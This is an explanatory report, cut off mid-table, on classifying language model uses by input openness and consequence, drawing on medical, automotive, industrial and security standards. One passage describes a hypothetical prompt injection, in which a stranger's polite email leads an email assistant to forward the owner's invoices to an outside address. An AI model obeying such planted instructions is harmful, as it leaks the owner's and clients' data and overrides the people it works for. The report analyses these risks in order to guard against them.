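# Classifying language model uses by input openness and consequence

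## What is being classified, and why should safeguards differ between uses?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Organisations now use the same few models for very different work, from sorting forms to answering customers to sending email. Mistakes in this work may cause anything from mild annoyance to serious injury, so it makes little sense to apply the same safeguards to every use. Engineers who build medical devices, cars and industrial plant have dealt with a similar problem for decades by sorting systems into classes that determine how much checking and protection each system needs. Lawmakers have started to do something similar for artificial intelligence.

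One could classify uses of language models by two properties. *Input openness* is how little the deployer (the organisation that puts the model into use) restricts what goes into the model and who writes it. *Consequence* is the worst credible harm from a wrong output or action, taking into account its severity, how hard it is to reverse and how many people it affects. This illustrative scheme borrows from existing standards, but no regulator or standards body has adopted it, and it may be too crude.

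### Four uses of one model

This report classifies *uses* of language models. A use is a language model in a particular setting, with particular inputs, tools, users and purpose. Four invented examples, all built on the same model, show how much uses can differ.

- (a) A landlord's repair tool. Staff enter each request through fixed menus (building, type of fault, date) and the model ranks the queue. Emergencies such as gas leaks go to a telephone line instead.
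- (b) A shop's public chatbot. Anyone can type anything, and the chatbot answers questions about sizes, opening hours and returns. It has no access to orders, payments or customer accounts, so it cannot act.
- (c) A prescription renewal tool. A patient fills in a fixed questionnaire, and the tool can renew a drug only if a doctor has prescribed it before and it appears on a short list.
- (d) An email assistant. It processes everything that arrives in its owner's inbox, including mail from strangers, and it can send replies in the owner's name.

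Example (d) is an *agent*, a language model that carries out steps with tools, such as sending email or running code. Like (d), the chatbot in (b) takes in strangers' text, but its mistakes stay on the screen until a customer acts on them. The repair tool and the prescription tool both accept only a narrow set of answers, but a bad renewal can keep someone on the wrong drug, whereas a bad ranking delays a plumber.

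### Why the use matters as well as the model

Safety engineers have long assessed products in the place where people will use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety, and give the example of a humanoid robot that needs almost entirely different safeguards in a care home than in a factory. In the care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply and concentrate on the integrity of its control software. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the same robot's autonomy before they start work.

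The car industry's standard ISO 26262 allows engineers to analyse a part independently of its use, which is close to assessing it once for all settings. McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this is difficult. An electric motor might drive each wheel separately or only the rear axle, and the analyst has to work through every arrangement, which is harder than analysing one actual car. The same analysis would be much harder for a language model, since nobody can list all the ways it might be used.

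Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the point further in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their best example is phishing, the use of fraudulent email to trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of a phishing email may be ordinary, such as a reminder about a project deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. To refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. The defence therefore has to be elsewhere, for instance in the scanners that check incoming mail.

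Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay's argument is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they think it holds less strongly for accidents and hostile inputs. They also accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. European law already covers both the model and its surroundings. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, whatever product they end up in.

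The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes, all four example uses benefit. But training cannot settle whether the assistant in (d) should send mail without asking its owner first, because that depends on what is in the inbox and who can write to it. A classification of uses therefore supplements the developer's work on the model.

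### Risk, and the trouble with likelihood

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and most safety fields use a similar definition. A common harm that wastes a minute of someone's time may matter less than a rare one that kills someone.

Severity is the easier part to judge for a language model. One can look at what the system is able to do and ask how badly it could end. Likelihood is much harder, and a little notation shows why. Write x for an input, p(x) for how often that input turns up, and f(x) for the chance that the model responds to it in a harmful way. The likelihood of harm on any one occasion is then

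Σ p(x) · f(x), summed over every possible input x.

For the repair tool in (a), this sum is manageable. If the form has five menus with ten options each, there are 100,000 possible requests. A tester can run them all, and last year's records give a fair estimate of how often each kind comes up. For (b) and (d), the sum can't be computed in practice. A message of one hundred words, drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand, has 10^400 possible forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

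Similar inputs can carry different risks. Kennesaw State University's *Large Language Model Usage* (2024) compares asking a model for a substitute restaurant because the first is closed with asking for a substitute ingredient for a casserole. The requests have the same structure, but a made-up restaurant wastes a minute, while a bad ingredient can make someone ill.

People who want the system to fail choose their inputs deliberately. A stranger who wants the assistant in (d) to leak documents searches for an x where f(x) is high, sends it, and keeps sending it if it works. This makes p(x) unstable, so an average over past traffic does very little to predict the next attack.

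Some frameworks ask assessors to score likelihood as well as severity. *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, by the American policy group SCSP and the Johns Hopkins University laboratory JHUAPL, gives regulators four factors for each. The severity factors are scale, scope, duration and whether the harm falls disproportionately on some group. The likelihood factors are probability, frequency, how hard the failure is to detect in time, and how little choice people have about exposure. To score probability, regulators consider, among other things, whether the same harm has happened before, including in similar uses. This helps with an established use but not much with a new one. According to the framework, its one-to-five scores are only relative, so a 4 is not twice as much as a 2.

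Regulators of medical devices met the same problem with computer security. In its 2026 guidance on device cybersecurity, FDA, the US agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, accepts that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. Assessors instead examine the device's design for *exploitability*, meaning how readily someone could make use of its weaknesses.

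Classifying uses by input openness is a proposal of the same kind. Anyone can see from the design of the assistant in (d) that strangers write its input, even though nobody knows the probability that it will go wrong next month. The more a deployer restricts inputs, the fewer a tester has to cover and the fewer chances an attacker has to choose a bad one. A deployer can also determine how open the inputs are before launch, when there are no incident records.

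It is only a partial stand-in, and example (c) shows where it falls short. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot closely resembling (c), run with the company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part legally in medical decisions about renewals. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot issue new ones, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs.

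The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) still wanted the pilot suspended at once, arguing in its letter that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. This harm could occur even if the patient answered every question honestly and the software followed its rules perfectly, because the task leaves out the assessment a doctor would make. In the notation above, f(x) may be high for ordinary values of x. Measuring openness would not detect this, which is one reason consequence needs its own axis.

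Early results from the pilot do not settle the argument. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request then, so this is weak evidence of how the system would perform alone. Outside testers had also found potential weaknesses under hostile use, while the Office judged that the pilot's protections substantially limit the chance of harm to "typical users". The likelihood of harm differs between these two cases because different people are writing the input. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported that Utah had since approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

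### What proportionate means

A *safeguard* is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a limit on what the system may do, a filter, a test, or a person who checks the output. *Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system behaves as required. For example, a filter is a safeguard, and a record of how often it fails is part of the assurance.

McDermid and colleagues describe how, in traditional safety engineering, developers of critical software have to verify it more rigorously and produce deeper evidence as the consequences of a malfunction grow. The people who scrutinise the work are generally more independent too. Many standards formalise this with *assurance classes*, which set how much rigour, evidence or protection a system needs. A *tier* is a looser risk category used in a law, a policy or a company's own rules, with whatever duties the rule-makers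 chose to attach.

Classes and tiers are both meant to be proportionate. The European Commission's *Recital 26*, in the AI Act's preamble, explains this as fitting the type and content of the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks. FDA gives a more concrete example. A simple thermometer with no connections needs few security controls, but it needs considerably more if it joins a network or forms part of a control loop on which someone's safety depends. Joining a network widens what can reach the device, and being in the control loop gives a wrong reading more serious consequences. These two changes correspond roughly to the axes of input openness and consequence.

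Safeguards can be too strict as well as too weak. Suppose a law required the shop in (b) to have an employee approve every answer and to commission an independent assessment after each update of the model. Customers would have to wait for an employee even to learn whether the shop opens on Sunday, and the harm avoided would mostly be a wasted trip. The shop would probably drop the chatbot, or its staff would start approving answers without reading them, which is arguably worse because it looks like a safeguard. *Risk levels*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), lists customer service chatbots, along with spam filters and computer games, among the applications that present no particular risk and carry few or no duties.

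Suppose the owner of the assistant in (d) uses only the safeguards that were adequate in (b), perhaps a notice that the replies come from an AI and a filter for abusive language. A stranger sends a polite email that includes an instruction for the assistant to forward the owner's recent invoices to a new address. This is a *prompt injection*, text in a model's input that makes it follow someone other than its user or deployer. The model receives both the owner's instructions and the stranger's message as text, and it may act on the wrong one. The abuse filter doesn't catch the email because it is polite. The assistant sends the invoices, and nobody can recall them. This also exposes the owner's clients, who never chose to rely on the assistant.

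### An early attempt to classify by context

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tried to describe AI systems along these lines before ChatGPT existed. Its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (OECD, 2022) sets out five dimensions: the people and environment affected, the economic context, the data and input, the model, and the task and output. Each dimension has a checklist. Under task and output, for example, the assessor records how autonomously the system acts and what part humans play.

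The OECD group used GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, as one of its worked examples. It classified a single application, creative writing, because it held that each application built on the model has to be considered in its own social and economic context. It noted that a tool giving medical advice with the same model would need different treatment. The framework also includes an argument like the one about the shop's chatbot, that systems in low-risk settings, such as restaurant recommendations, may not need costly layers of verification.

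Two of the five dimensions roughly match the two axes. The input checklist covers whether data are structured and whether they come from experts, observation or other sources, but not whether the person writing the input might be hostile, which is the main thing to know about (d). The OECD also did not attach any safeguards. It thought that someone should group applications into a few risk levels, because nobody can assess every possible use in advance, but it left that for later work. An official who completed the whole checklist for the email assistant would have a careful description of it but no rule on whether it may send mail unsupervised.

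## How do medical device and safety standards assign a class?

Unlike the OECD's checklist, IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, imposes requirements based on the result. A manufacturer answers a few questions to determine whether its software is class A, B or C, and must then produce the documents and run the tests required for that class. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical and electronic technology, issued the standard in 2006 and amended it in 2015. After two decades of use, its weak points are well known.

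### Classes A, B and C

The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, gives a simplified version of the classes. Class A software cannot injure anyone. Class B software can injure someone, but not seriously. Class C software, such as the software that controls a ventilator, can kill or seriously injure someone. An injury counts as serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage.

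The 2015 amendment turned the choice of class into a decision tree, which LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* reproduces in part. The tree runs as follows.

1. The software starts in class C. If the manufacturer never does the classification, it stays there.
2. Can a failure of the software lead to a hazardous situation? IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) defines this as circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard. If the answer is no, the software is class A.
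3. If the answer is yes, the manufacturer takes account of precautions outside the software. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software is class A.
4. If the risk is still unacceptable, severity decides. The software is class B if the worst injury is not serious and class C if it is.

A precaution outside the software might be a motor that physically cannot turn fast enough to hurt anyone, or a person who checks a value before using it. A check inside the same software does not lower the class.

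Suppose the standard applies to example (c), the prescription renewal tool. A wrong renewal can leave a patient on a drug that has become dangerous, perhaps because another doctor has since prescribed something that interacts with it. If nothing outside the tool would catch the mistake, the risk is unacceptable and the patient could die, so the tool is class C. If a doctor reviews every renewal and the manufacturer can show that the review works, the tool might drop straight to class A.

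The third step is badly worded. The Johner Institute points out that regulators generally do not let a product with unacceptable risks onto the market, so a manufacturer could argue that everything on sale is class A. The step makes more sense as a question about what would happen if nobody could rely on the software or any precautions inside it.

In Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Christian Kaestner, who has worked on the standard since 2013, says the 2015 amendment was supposed to help manufacturers classify their software more sensibly, because they kept ending up in class C. He concedes that whether it worked is debatable.

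### Why the class assumes that the software fails

When choosing a class, a manufacturer assumes that the probability of software failure is 1, so it cannot get a lower class by arguing that its software hardly ever fails.

This rule has caused much confusion. The 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of malfunction because nobody agreed on how to estimate software failures with traditional statistics. Some auditors took this as a statement about actual risk, but almost no stand-alone medical software would be acceptable if it were certain to fail. According to the Johner Institute, the 2015 amendment limits the assumption to the choice of class, so manufacturers can use realistic probabilities when they later estimate the product's real risks.

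Even if software is certain to fail, it may not harm the patient, and the probability of harm depends on how it fails. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* gives the example of software that recommends one of five drugs, when 1% of patients are allergic to drug A. If the software fails by always selecting drug A, about 1% of patients will react badly (assuming that everyone with the allergy reacts). If it fails by selecting a drug at random, only a fifth of patients receive drug A, and the figure drops to 0.2%.

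In the notation of the previous section, f(x) is the chance of a harmful response to input x. The manufacturer sets it to 1 for the worst input and bases the class on how bad the result would be. This is crude, but the class then doesn't depend on an estimate of f(x) that nobody can defend.

### What each class requires

The table shows the main development activities that the manufacturer has to carry out in each class.

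| Activity | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed design | No | In part | Yes |
| Writing the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verifying individual units | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integration testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing the whole system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controlled release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

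For example, an infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein, and one software requirement might be that the pump stops and sounds an alarm when there is air in the line. The architecture shows which component reads the air sensor, which one drives the motor, and how they communicate. The detailed design covers what the sensor component does with an impossible reading. Unit verification checks that component on its own, and in class C it also covers issues such as memory overflows and fault handling. If the pump were class A, the manufacturer could write down the requirement, build the software and test the alarm on the finished product, without documenting anything in between.

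The biggest step between classes is from A to B. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, a paper on software for checking a radiotherapy unit, describes a major difference between these two classes in requirements, time and cost. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to look for an argument that their software belongs in class A.

The Johner Institute recommends that everyone develop to the class C standard, because professional developers would do a detailed design and test their units anyway. It also warns that arguing about the class sometimes takes more time than a lower class saves, and that a lower class makes undetected errors more likely. The institute calls the standard "the lower limit of non-professionalism", which is harsh but probably the right way to read it, since the class sets a minimum amount of work and doesn't ensure good software.

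A product can contain components of different classes if the manufacturer can show that they are sufficiently separate, but the product as a whole takes the class of its most dangerous component.

### The draft second edition

IEC is revising the standard, and the draft replaces the three classes with two "process rigour levels". NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes Level I as essentially the current class A and Level II as the current B and C combined. Manufacturers would no longer have to decide whether an injury is serious enough for class C, but they would still face the more consequential decision of whether the software belongs in the lowest category.

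The test for Level I isn't settled. Kaestner and Furlong's *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* says software qualifies if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm, or if the harm would be negligible. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports a different test from IEC's design specification, the short document that guides the revision. There, Level I requires a finding that the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, which is much stricter than "very unlikely", especially for a language model. The specification also puts any software that implements a risk control in Level II.

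The draft also loosens the assumption of failure. Kaestner and Furlong explain that manufacturers would still assume their software contains defects, but could argue that those defects seldom cause failures. If they cannot quantify how likely failures are, they have to assume the highest likelihood. Such an argument is reasonable for a simple program with a long record, but it reintroduces likelihood, which the 2015 text had excluded from the choice of class.

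The draft is stricter in other respects. Both levels would need an architecture and a record of the verification methods, and Level II would also need static code review, which examines the code without running it. The Johner Institute reports a discussion about letting manufacturers keep something like the old classes B and C as their own subdivisions of Level II.

Secondary sources have been unreliable about the second edition's publication date. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* announced that it would be published on 12 August 2026. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the committee had been working through almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing a second committee draft, which is still several stages from publication. The institute expected the final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, while IEC forecast October 2028. An earlier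 attempt at a second edition failed because the main parties could not agree, so publication may come later than 2029. The 2006 text with its 2015 amendment remains current.

The new edition will do little to address AI. Its draft scope, on BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software*, covers health software that contains AI but leaves out data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics or functionality", which are most of what one would want to check in a language model. In February 2025, NSF described AI planning as a key addition. By July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, the AI material was in a guidance annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

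### The IMDRF matrix

IEC 62304 classifies software by how severe the harm from a failure could be, but it has no separate factor for how people use the software's output. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, addressed this for software that is itself a medical device. Its categories combine the state of the patient's condition with the significance of the software's information to the healthcare decision.

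| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest impact on patients. Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone, or another device, will act on its output immediately or in the near term. It "drives" management if it guides the next step, for example by sorting patients according to urgency. It "informs" management if it sets out options or gathers information without triggering immediate action.

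Suppose the tool in (c) handles tablets for a condition that IMDRF would call serious. If the tool decides on renewals by itself, it treats the patient and is in category III. If it recommends a decision to a doctor, it drives management and is in category II. If it only summarises the questionnaire for the doctor, it is in category I. All three versions could use the same model and questionnaire.

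*Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* notes that both factors depend on the manufacturer's intended use, not on the technology. European device law sorts software similarly. Relying on intended use suits a classification of uses fairly well, since a manufacturer cannot change the class by switching from hand-written rules to a neural network. The drawback is that the matrix relies on the software's stated role. A tool that officially "informs" a doctor may in practice make the decision if the doctor has forty summaries to read in a morning.

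### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses three ratings. An analyst considers one malfunction in one driving situation and rates:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 (practically never) to E4, which typically means that the car spends more than a tenth of its driving time in the situation;
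- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3, which typically means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm.

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. A category below A, called QM, requires only the manufacturer's ordinary quality management. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result if none of them is zero. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

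An electric motor that helps the driver steer could malfunction and suddenly turn the wheel by itself at motorway speed. A crash could kill people, so severity is S3. Many cars spend a good part of their time on fast roads, so exposure is E4. If the motor can overpower most drivers, controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, so preventing this malfunction becomes an ASIL D goal.

If the motor were weaker, so that at least 90% of drivers could resist it, controllability would become C2 and the level would fall to C. If 99% could resist it, the rating would be C1 and the level B. The crash would be just as deadly, but more drivers would avoid it.

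The exposure rating describes how often the car is in the dangerous situation, not how often the motor malfunctions. The analyst also ignores any safety mechanisms built into the steering system when choosing the ratings. Like a manufacturer using IEC 62304, the analyst assumes the fault has occurred and works out how bad it would be.

Higher levels involve more work. At level D, the standard strongly recommends tests that show how each condition in decision logic can change the outcome. The standard also sets target rates for random hardware failures, the strictest being fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at level D. For software, it prescribes methods instead of a target rate.

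### Failure targets in industrial plant

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with numerical failure targets. For safety functions that act only occasionally, the target is a probability of failing when needed. For functions that operate often or continuously, it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

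| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The level depends on how much the safety function has to reduce risk. For example, a chemical tank might burst about once in 10 years without protection, while the company and its regulator will tolerate one burst in 50,000 years. An automatic shutdown would have to make bursts 5,000 times rarer, so it could fail at most once in every 5,000 times the pressure rises too far. That failure probability, 0.0002, falls within SIL 3. If the required reduction were greater than SIL 4 can provide, the engineers would have to add another protection, such as a mechanical relief valve, or redesign the tank.

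A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, which here means the sensor, the logic and the valve together. A program has no failure rate apart from the system it runs in and the demands on it, although people do speak of "SIL 3 software".

Engineers can estimate how often the valve will stick because valves wear out and there are records of their failures. Software fails when an input reaches a mistake that was there from the start, rather than through wear. For software, IEC 61508 therefore lists development and testing techniques, which it recommends more strongly as the level rises. Developers follow this list instead of calculating a failure rate as engineers do for hardware, and the plant's risk assessment then assumes the software is good enough for the target.

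### Do higher classes actually mean fewer failures?

This last step is the most questionable part of the scheme, because there is little direct evidence that software built with the SIL 3 techniques fails at a SIL 3 rate. Critics have long objected to the circular reasoning that a system is SIL 3 because its developers followed the process for SIL 3 systems.

Ordinary testing cannot come close to confirming a rate of 10^-8 dangerous failures per hour, which is one failure in about 11,400 years of operation. Even a thousand identical units would produce only one failure every 11 years or so, and by then the manufacturer would probably have changed the software.

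The Johner Institute offers manufacturers much more modest figures. If a team follows IEC 62304, and ideally the software part of IEC 61508 too, and its tests run almost all of the code, the institute thinks it can assume a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 per use case for new software. For software with a good record in service, the probability should be at least ten times lower. The institute does not derive these figures from data, and "per use case" is not quite the same as "per demand". Still, 1 in 100 is only the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, which is a strikingly weak claim from a consultancy that recommends these methods.

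The institute also cites requirements of 10^-9 failures per hour in civil aviation and 10^-12 on railways, and adds that software does not necessarily reach them. Manufacturers usually meet such targets with hardware measures such as redundancy.

Counting defects doesn't tell you the failure rate either. The Johner Institute quotes an estimate of 30 defects per thousand lines for commercial software such as Windows XP. That comes to more than a million defects, yet Windows XP ran for an average of 300 hours between failures. Most defects are in code that rarely runs, or have no noticeable effect when it does. A process that removes a handful of defects might therefore lower the failure rate more than one that removes half of them.

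Some evidence supports individual techniques. The institute describes a study of hundreds of open-source projects by Gopinath and colleagues, which found that tests running more of a program's statements also caught more faults. In a comparable project, tests that run 80% of the statements might catch about 70% of the faults. But the researchers created these faults by deliberately altering the code, and catching faults in tests is only indirect evidence of how often software would fail in a hospital.

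Defenders of the classes can reply that predicting failure rates was never the main purpose. No organisation can check everything with equal care, and it can use the classes to decide where to put its best engineers and most of its testing time. Classes also help auditors find omissions. An auditor cannot observe a failure rate of 10^-8, but can see that a class C product has no detailed design, or that nobody tested a particular unit. Under BSI's draft scope for the new IEC 62304, an assessor likewise establishes conformity by inspecting the documents and activities required for the level.

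This defence works well for IEC 62304, which does not tie its classes to failure rates, but less well for IEC 61508. If an engineer enters 0.0002 into a plant's risk calculation because the programmers used the recommended techniques, the result looks far more certain than it is. The engineer would do better to use the class to decide what work to require, and to look elsewhere for evidence of reliability.

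### Crossing the role of AI with how well engineers can check it

All these standards predate language models, and they mostly assume that developers can explain how their software works. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, is a 2024 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC on what to do when developers can't. It sorts AI along two dimensions.

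The usage level describes what the AI has to do with a safety function:

- A: the AI is part of the safety system while it operates. A1 means that it can take automated decisions about the system's function, and A2 means that it cannot, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
- B: engineers use the AI only while developing the safety system, with the same split into B1 and B2.
- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by making emergencies more frequent.
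- D: the AI is outside the safety function and separate enough to have no effect on it.

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI. In Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and additional methods to achieve them, such as extra verification. In Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

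In the chemical tank example, a language model that decides whether to shut the plant down is at level A1. If it helps a programmer write the shutdown code, it is at level B. If it advises operators on daily settings while a separate system handles emergencies, it is probably at level C, because bad advice could raise the pressure more often. This last arrangement is much easier to defend because the shutdown system works the same way however strange the model's advice is, although the engineers do have to allow for more frequent emergencies.

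The technology class is harder to decide, and it may depend on input openness. A model that accepts any text would be hard to place below Class III. If the model receives only a few menu choices, as in the landlord's repair tool, a tester can run every combination, so the case for Class II is stronger.

TR 5469 is informative, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have planned a successor that will contain requirements, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440.

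### What carries over to language models

The assumption of failure applies almost unchanged to language models, and it is arguably better justified for them than for infusion pumps. A deployer can assume that the email assistant in (d) will obey a stranger's instructions, without estimating how often, and ask what the assistant could do next. If it can send any document in the mailbox to any address, the result could be very bad, however well the model did in tests. Under the same assumption, the shop's chatbot in (b) shows a wrong answer on a screen.

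Starting in the highest class is also worth copying, because whoever wants fewer safeguards then has to justify a lower class. The deployer of a harmless chatbot could do this in perhaps an hour.

Controllability also transfers quite well. For a driver, it depends on having the time and strength to correct the steering. For the owner of the email assistant, it might depend on whether outgoing messages wait in a queue for ten minutes before sending, and whether the owner ever looks at it.

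The lists of required work need far more adaptation. Detailed design and unit verification are meant for programs that a developer has divided into parts with known purposes. A language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and no one can find the unit that handles drug interactions and test it alone. The deployer also usually hasn't built the model. IEC 62304 has a category for components like this, "software of unknown provenance", and requires the manufacturer to specify what it needs from them, review their known faults and manage the risks of using them. A deployer could do the same with a language model, though the list of known faults would be very incomplete.

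Ordinary software surrounds the model, including the form in (c), the list of permitted drugs, and the code in (d) that sends the mail. The existing requirements apply to these parts without much trouble, which is one reason to put important limits there rather than in the model's instructions.

The numerical targets do not carry over to language models. A rate such as one failure in 10,000 demands is meaningful only if future demands resemble past ones, and attackers choose theirs deliberately. ISO 26262's exposure rating has the same weakness, because an attacker can create a rare situation whenever it is useful.

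None of the class assignments described here depends directly on who writes the input. Suppose the company behind (c) adds a box to its questionnaire where patients can type anything to the model. The drugs, the patients and the worst outcome stay the same. Without an outside check, the tool is still class C under IEC 62304. Its IMDRF category does not change either, even though a tester can no longer list every possible completed questionnaire.

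## What do security standards add about hostile input?

The safety standards in the previous section mostly deal with faults, such as a stuck valve or a memory error, rather than with attackers who choose their inputs. Suppose one email in a million would make the assistant in (d) forward an invoice to a stranger. If such emails arrived only by chance, an owner who gets 100 emails a day would wait about 27 years on average for the first one, but an attacker who knows the right wording can send one at any time.

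Security standards account for such attackers, but they set their levels in different ways. The US government rates federal systems by how much damage a breach could do, the industrial standard IEC 62443 sets levels by how capable the attacker is, and the Common Criteria grade products by how closely evaluators have examined them.

### Rating the damage in US federal systems

US federal agencies have to rate an information system before they choose its protections. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2004, defines the ratings.

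An agency considers three kinds of loss. Confidentiality is lost when someone sees information they shouldn't, integrity when someone changes or destroys it without permission, and availability when people can't get at it in time. The agency rates the potential impact of each loss:

- Low means limited harm, such as a minor financial loss.
- Moderate means serious harm, such as a significant financial loss, or harm to people that is significant but not life-threatening.
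- High means severe or catastrophic harm, such as a major financial loss, a death or a life-threatening injury.

A second standard, FIPS 200, reduces the three ratings to one. Under NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), the system's impact level is the highest of the three:

impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability).

If a system holds several types of information, the agency first takes the highest rating among them for each kind of loss.

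Suppose a federal purchasing officer uses the email assistant in (d), and the inbox holds routine administrative mail and sensitive details of contracts that the agency has not yet advertised. A worked example in FIPS 199 rates the routine material low for all three losses, and the contract details moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability. The assistant therefore has the same ratings as the contract details, which makes it a moderate-impact system. Another example in the standard rates highly sensitive material from a criminal investigation high for confidentiality. If the inbox also received such material, even only twice a year, the assistant would become a high-impact system.

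The impact level determines a *baseline*, a starting set of security controls. A control is a safeguard, such as limiting who can log in or recording what users do. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) lists the baselines. The table uses an unofficial count from cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, which includes the "enhancements" that strengthen a basic control.

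| Baseline | All controls and enhancements | Access control only |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 149 | 11 |
| Moderate | 287 | 39 |
| High | 370 | 46 |

The first step up is the biggest, as it is from class A to class B in IEC 62304. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023), from the government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, lists 156, 323 and 410 controls, but these are FedRAMP's own larger sets. The same document confirms that NIST's low baseline has 149. NIST updated the underlying catalogue of controls in August 2025 but left the baselines unchanged.

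Agencies can adjust a baseline, but they have to account for every control and record why they removed any. A separate privacy baseline, with 96 controls and enhancements, applies at every impact level.

### Where the federal rule fits an email assistant badly

FIPS 199 rates information but not the programs that process it. NIST chose this approach to keep the method simple, assuming that the information alone gives a suitable worst case. That works for a filing system, but the worst case for an agent may depend on what it can do. The purchasing officer's assistant could accept a supplier's offer in the officer's name, which might do far more harm than a leak of anything in the inbox. An assessor could count a forged acceptance as a loss of integrity, since the definition of integrity includes authenticity, but nothing in the method prompts the assessor to look for one.

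According to NIST, the baselines also do not address insider threats or "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers who stay in a network for a long time). An agency that faces either probably needs extra controls. Insider threats matter for (d) because an assistant that follows a stranger's instructions behaves much like a dishonest insider. It uses the owner's account and has permission to read the files and send the mail.

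Access controls don't necessarily stop it either. FIPS 200 requires agencies to limit access to authorised users and processes acting on their behalf, and the assistant is such a process. It also requires agencies to limit the types of transaction a user may carry out. An agency could use this to forbid the assistant from sending attachments outside the agency, but someone has to think of and write that restriction.

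### Rating the attacker in industrial plant

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems, such as those running chemical plants and waterworks. According to an introductory guide from ISASecure, these systems became more vulnerable as plants adopted ordinary products like Microsoft Windows, connected them to more networks, and faced more capable attackers. The committee behind the series first considered using office computing standards, but found that those standards could not ensure a plant's safety and reliability.

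The series has four security levels, each defined by the attacker that the protection should withstand. The summary below draws on two company guides, itemis' *IEC 62443* and SEQRED's *IEC 62443*. The typical uses come from SEQRED's guide.

| Level | Protects against | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accidents and careless misuse | Building controls and other auxiliary systems |
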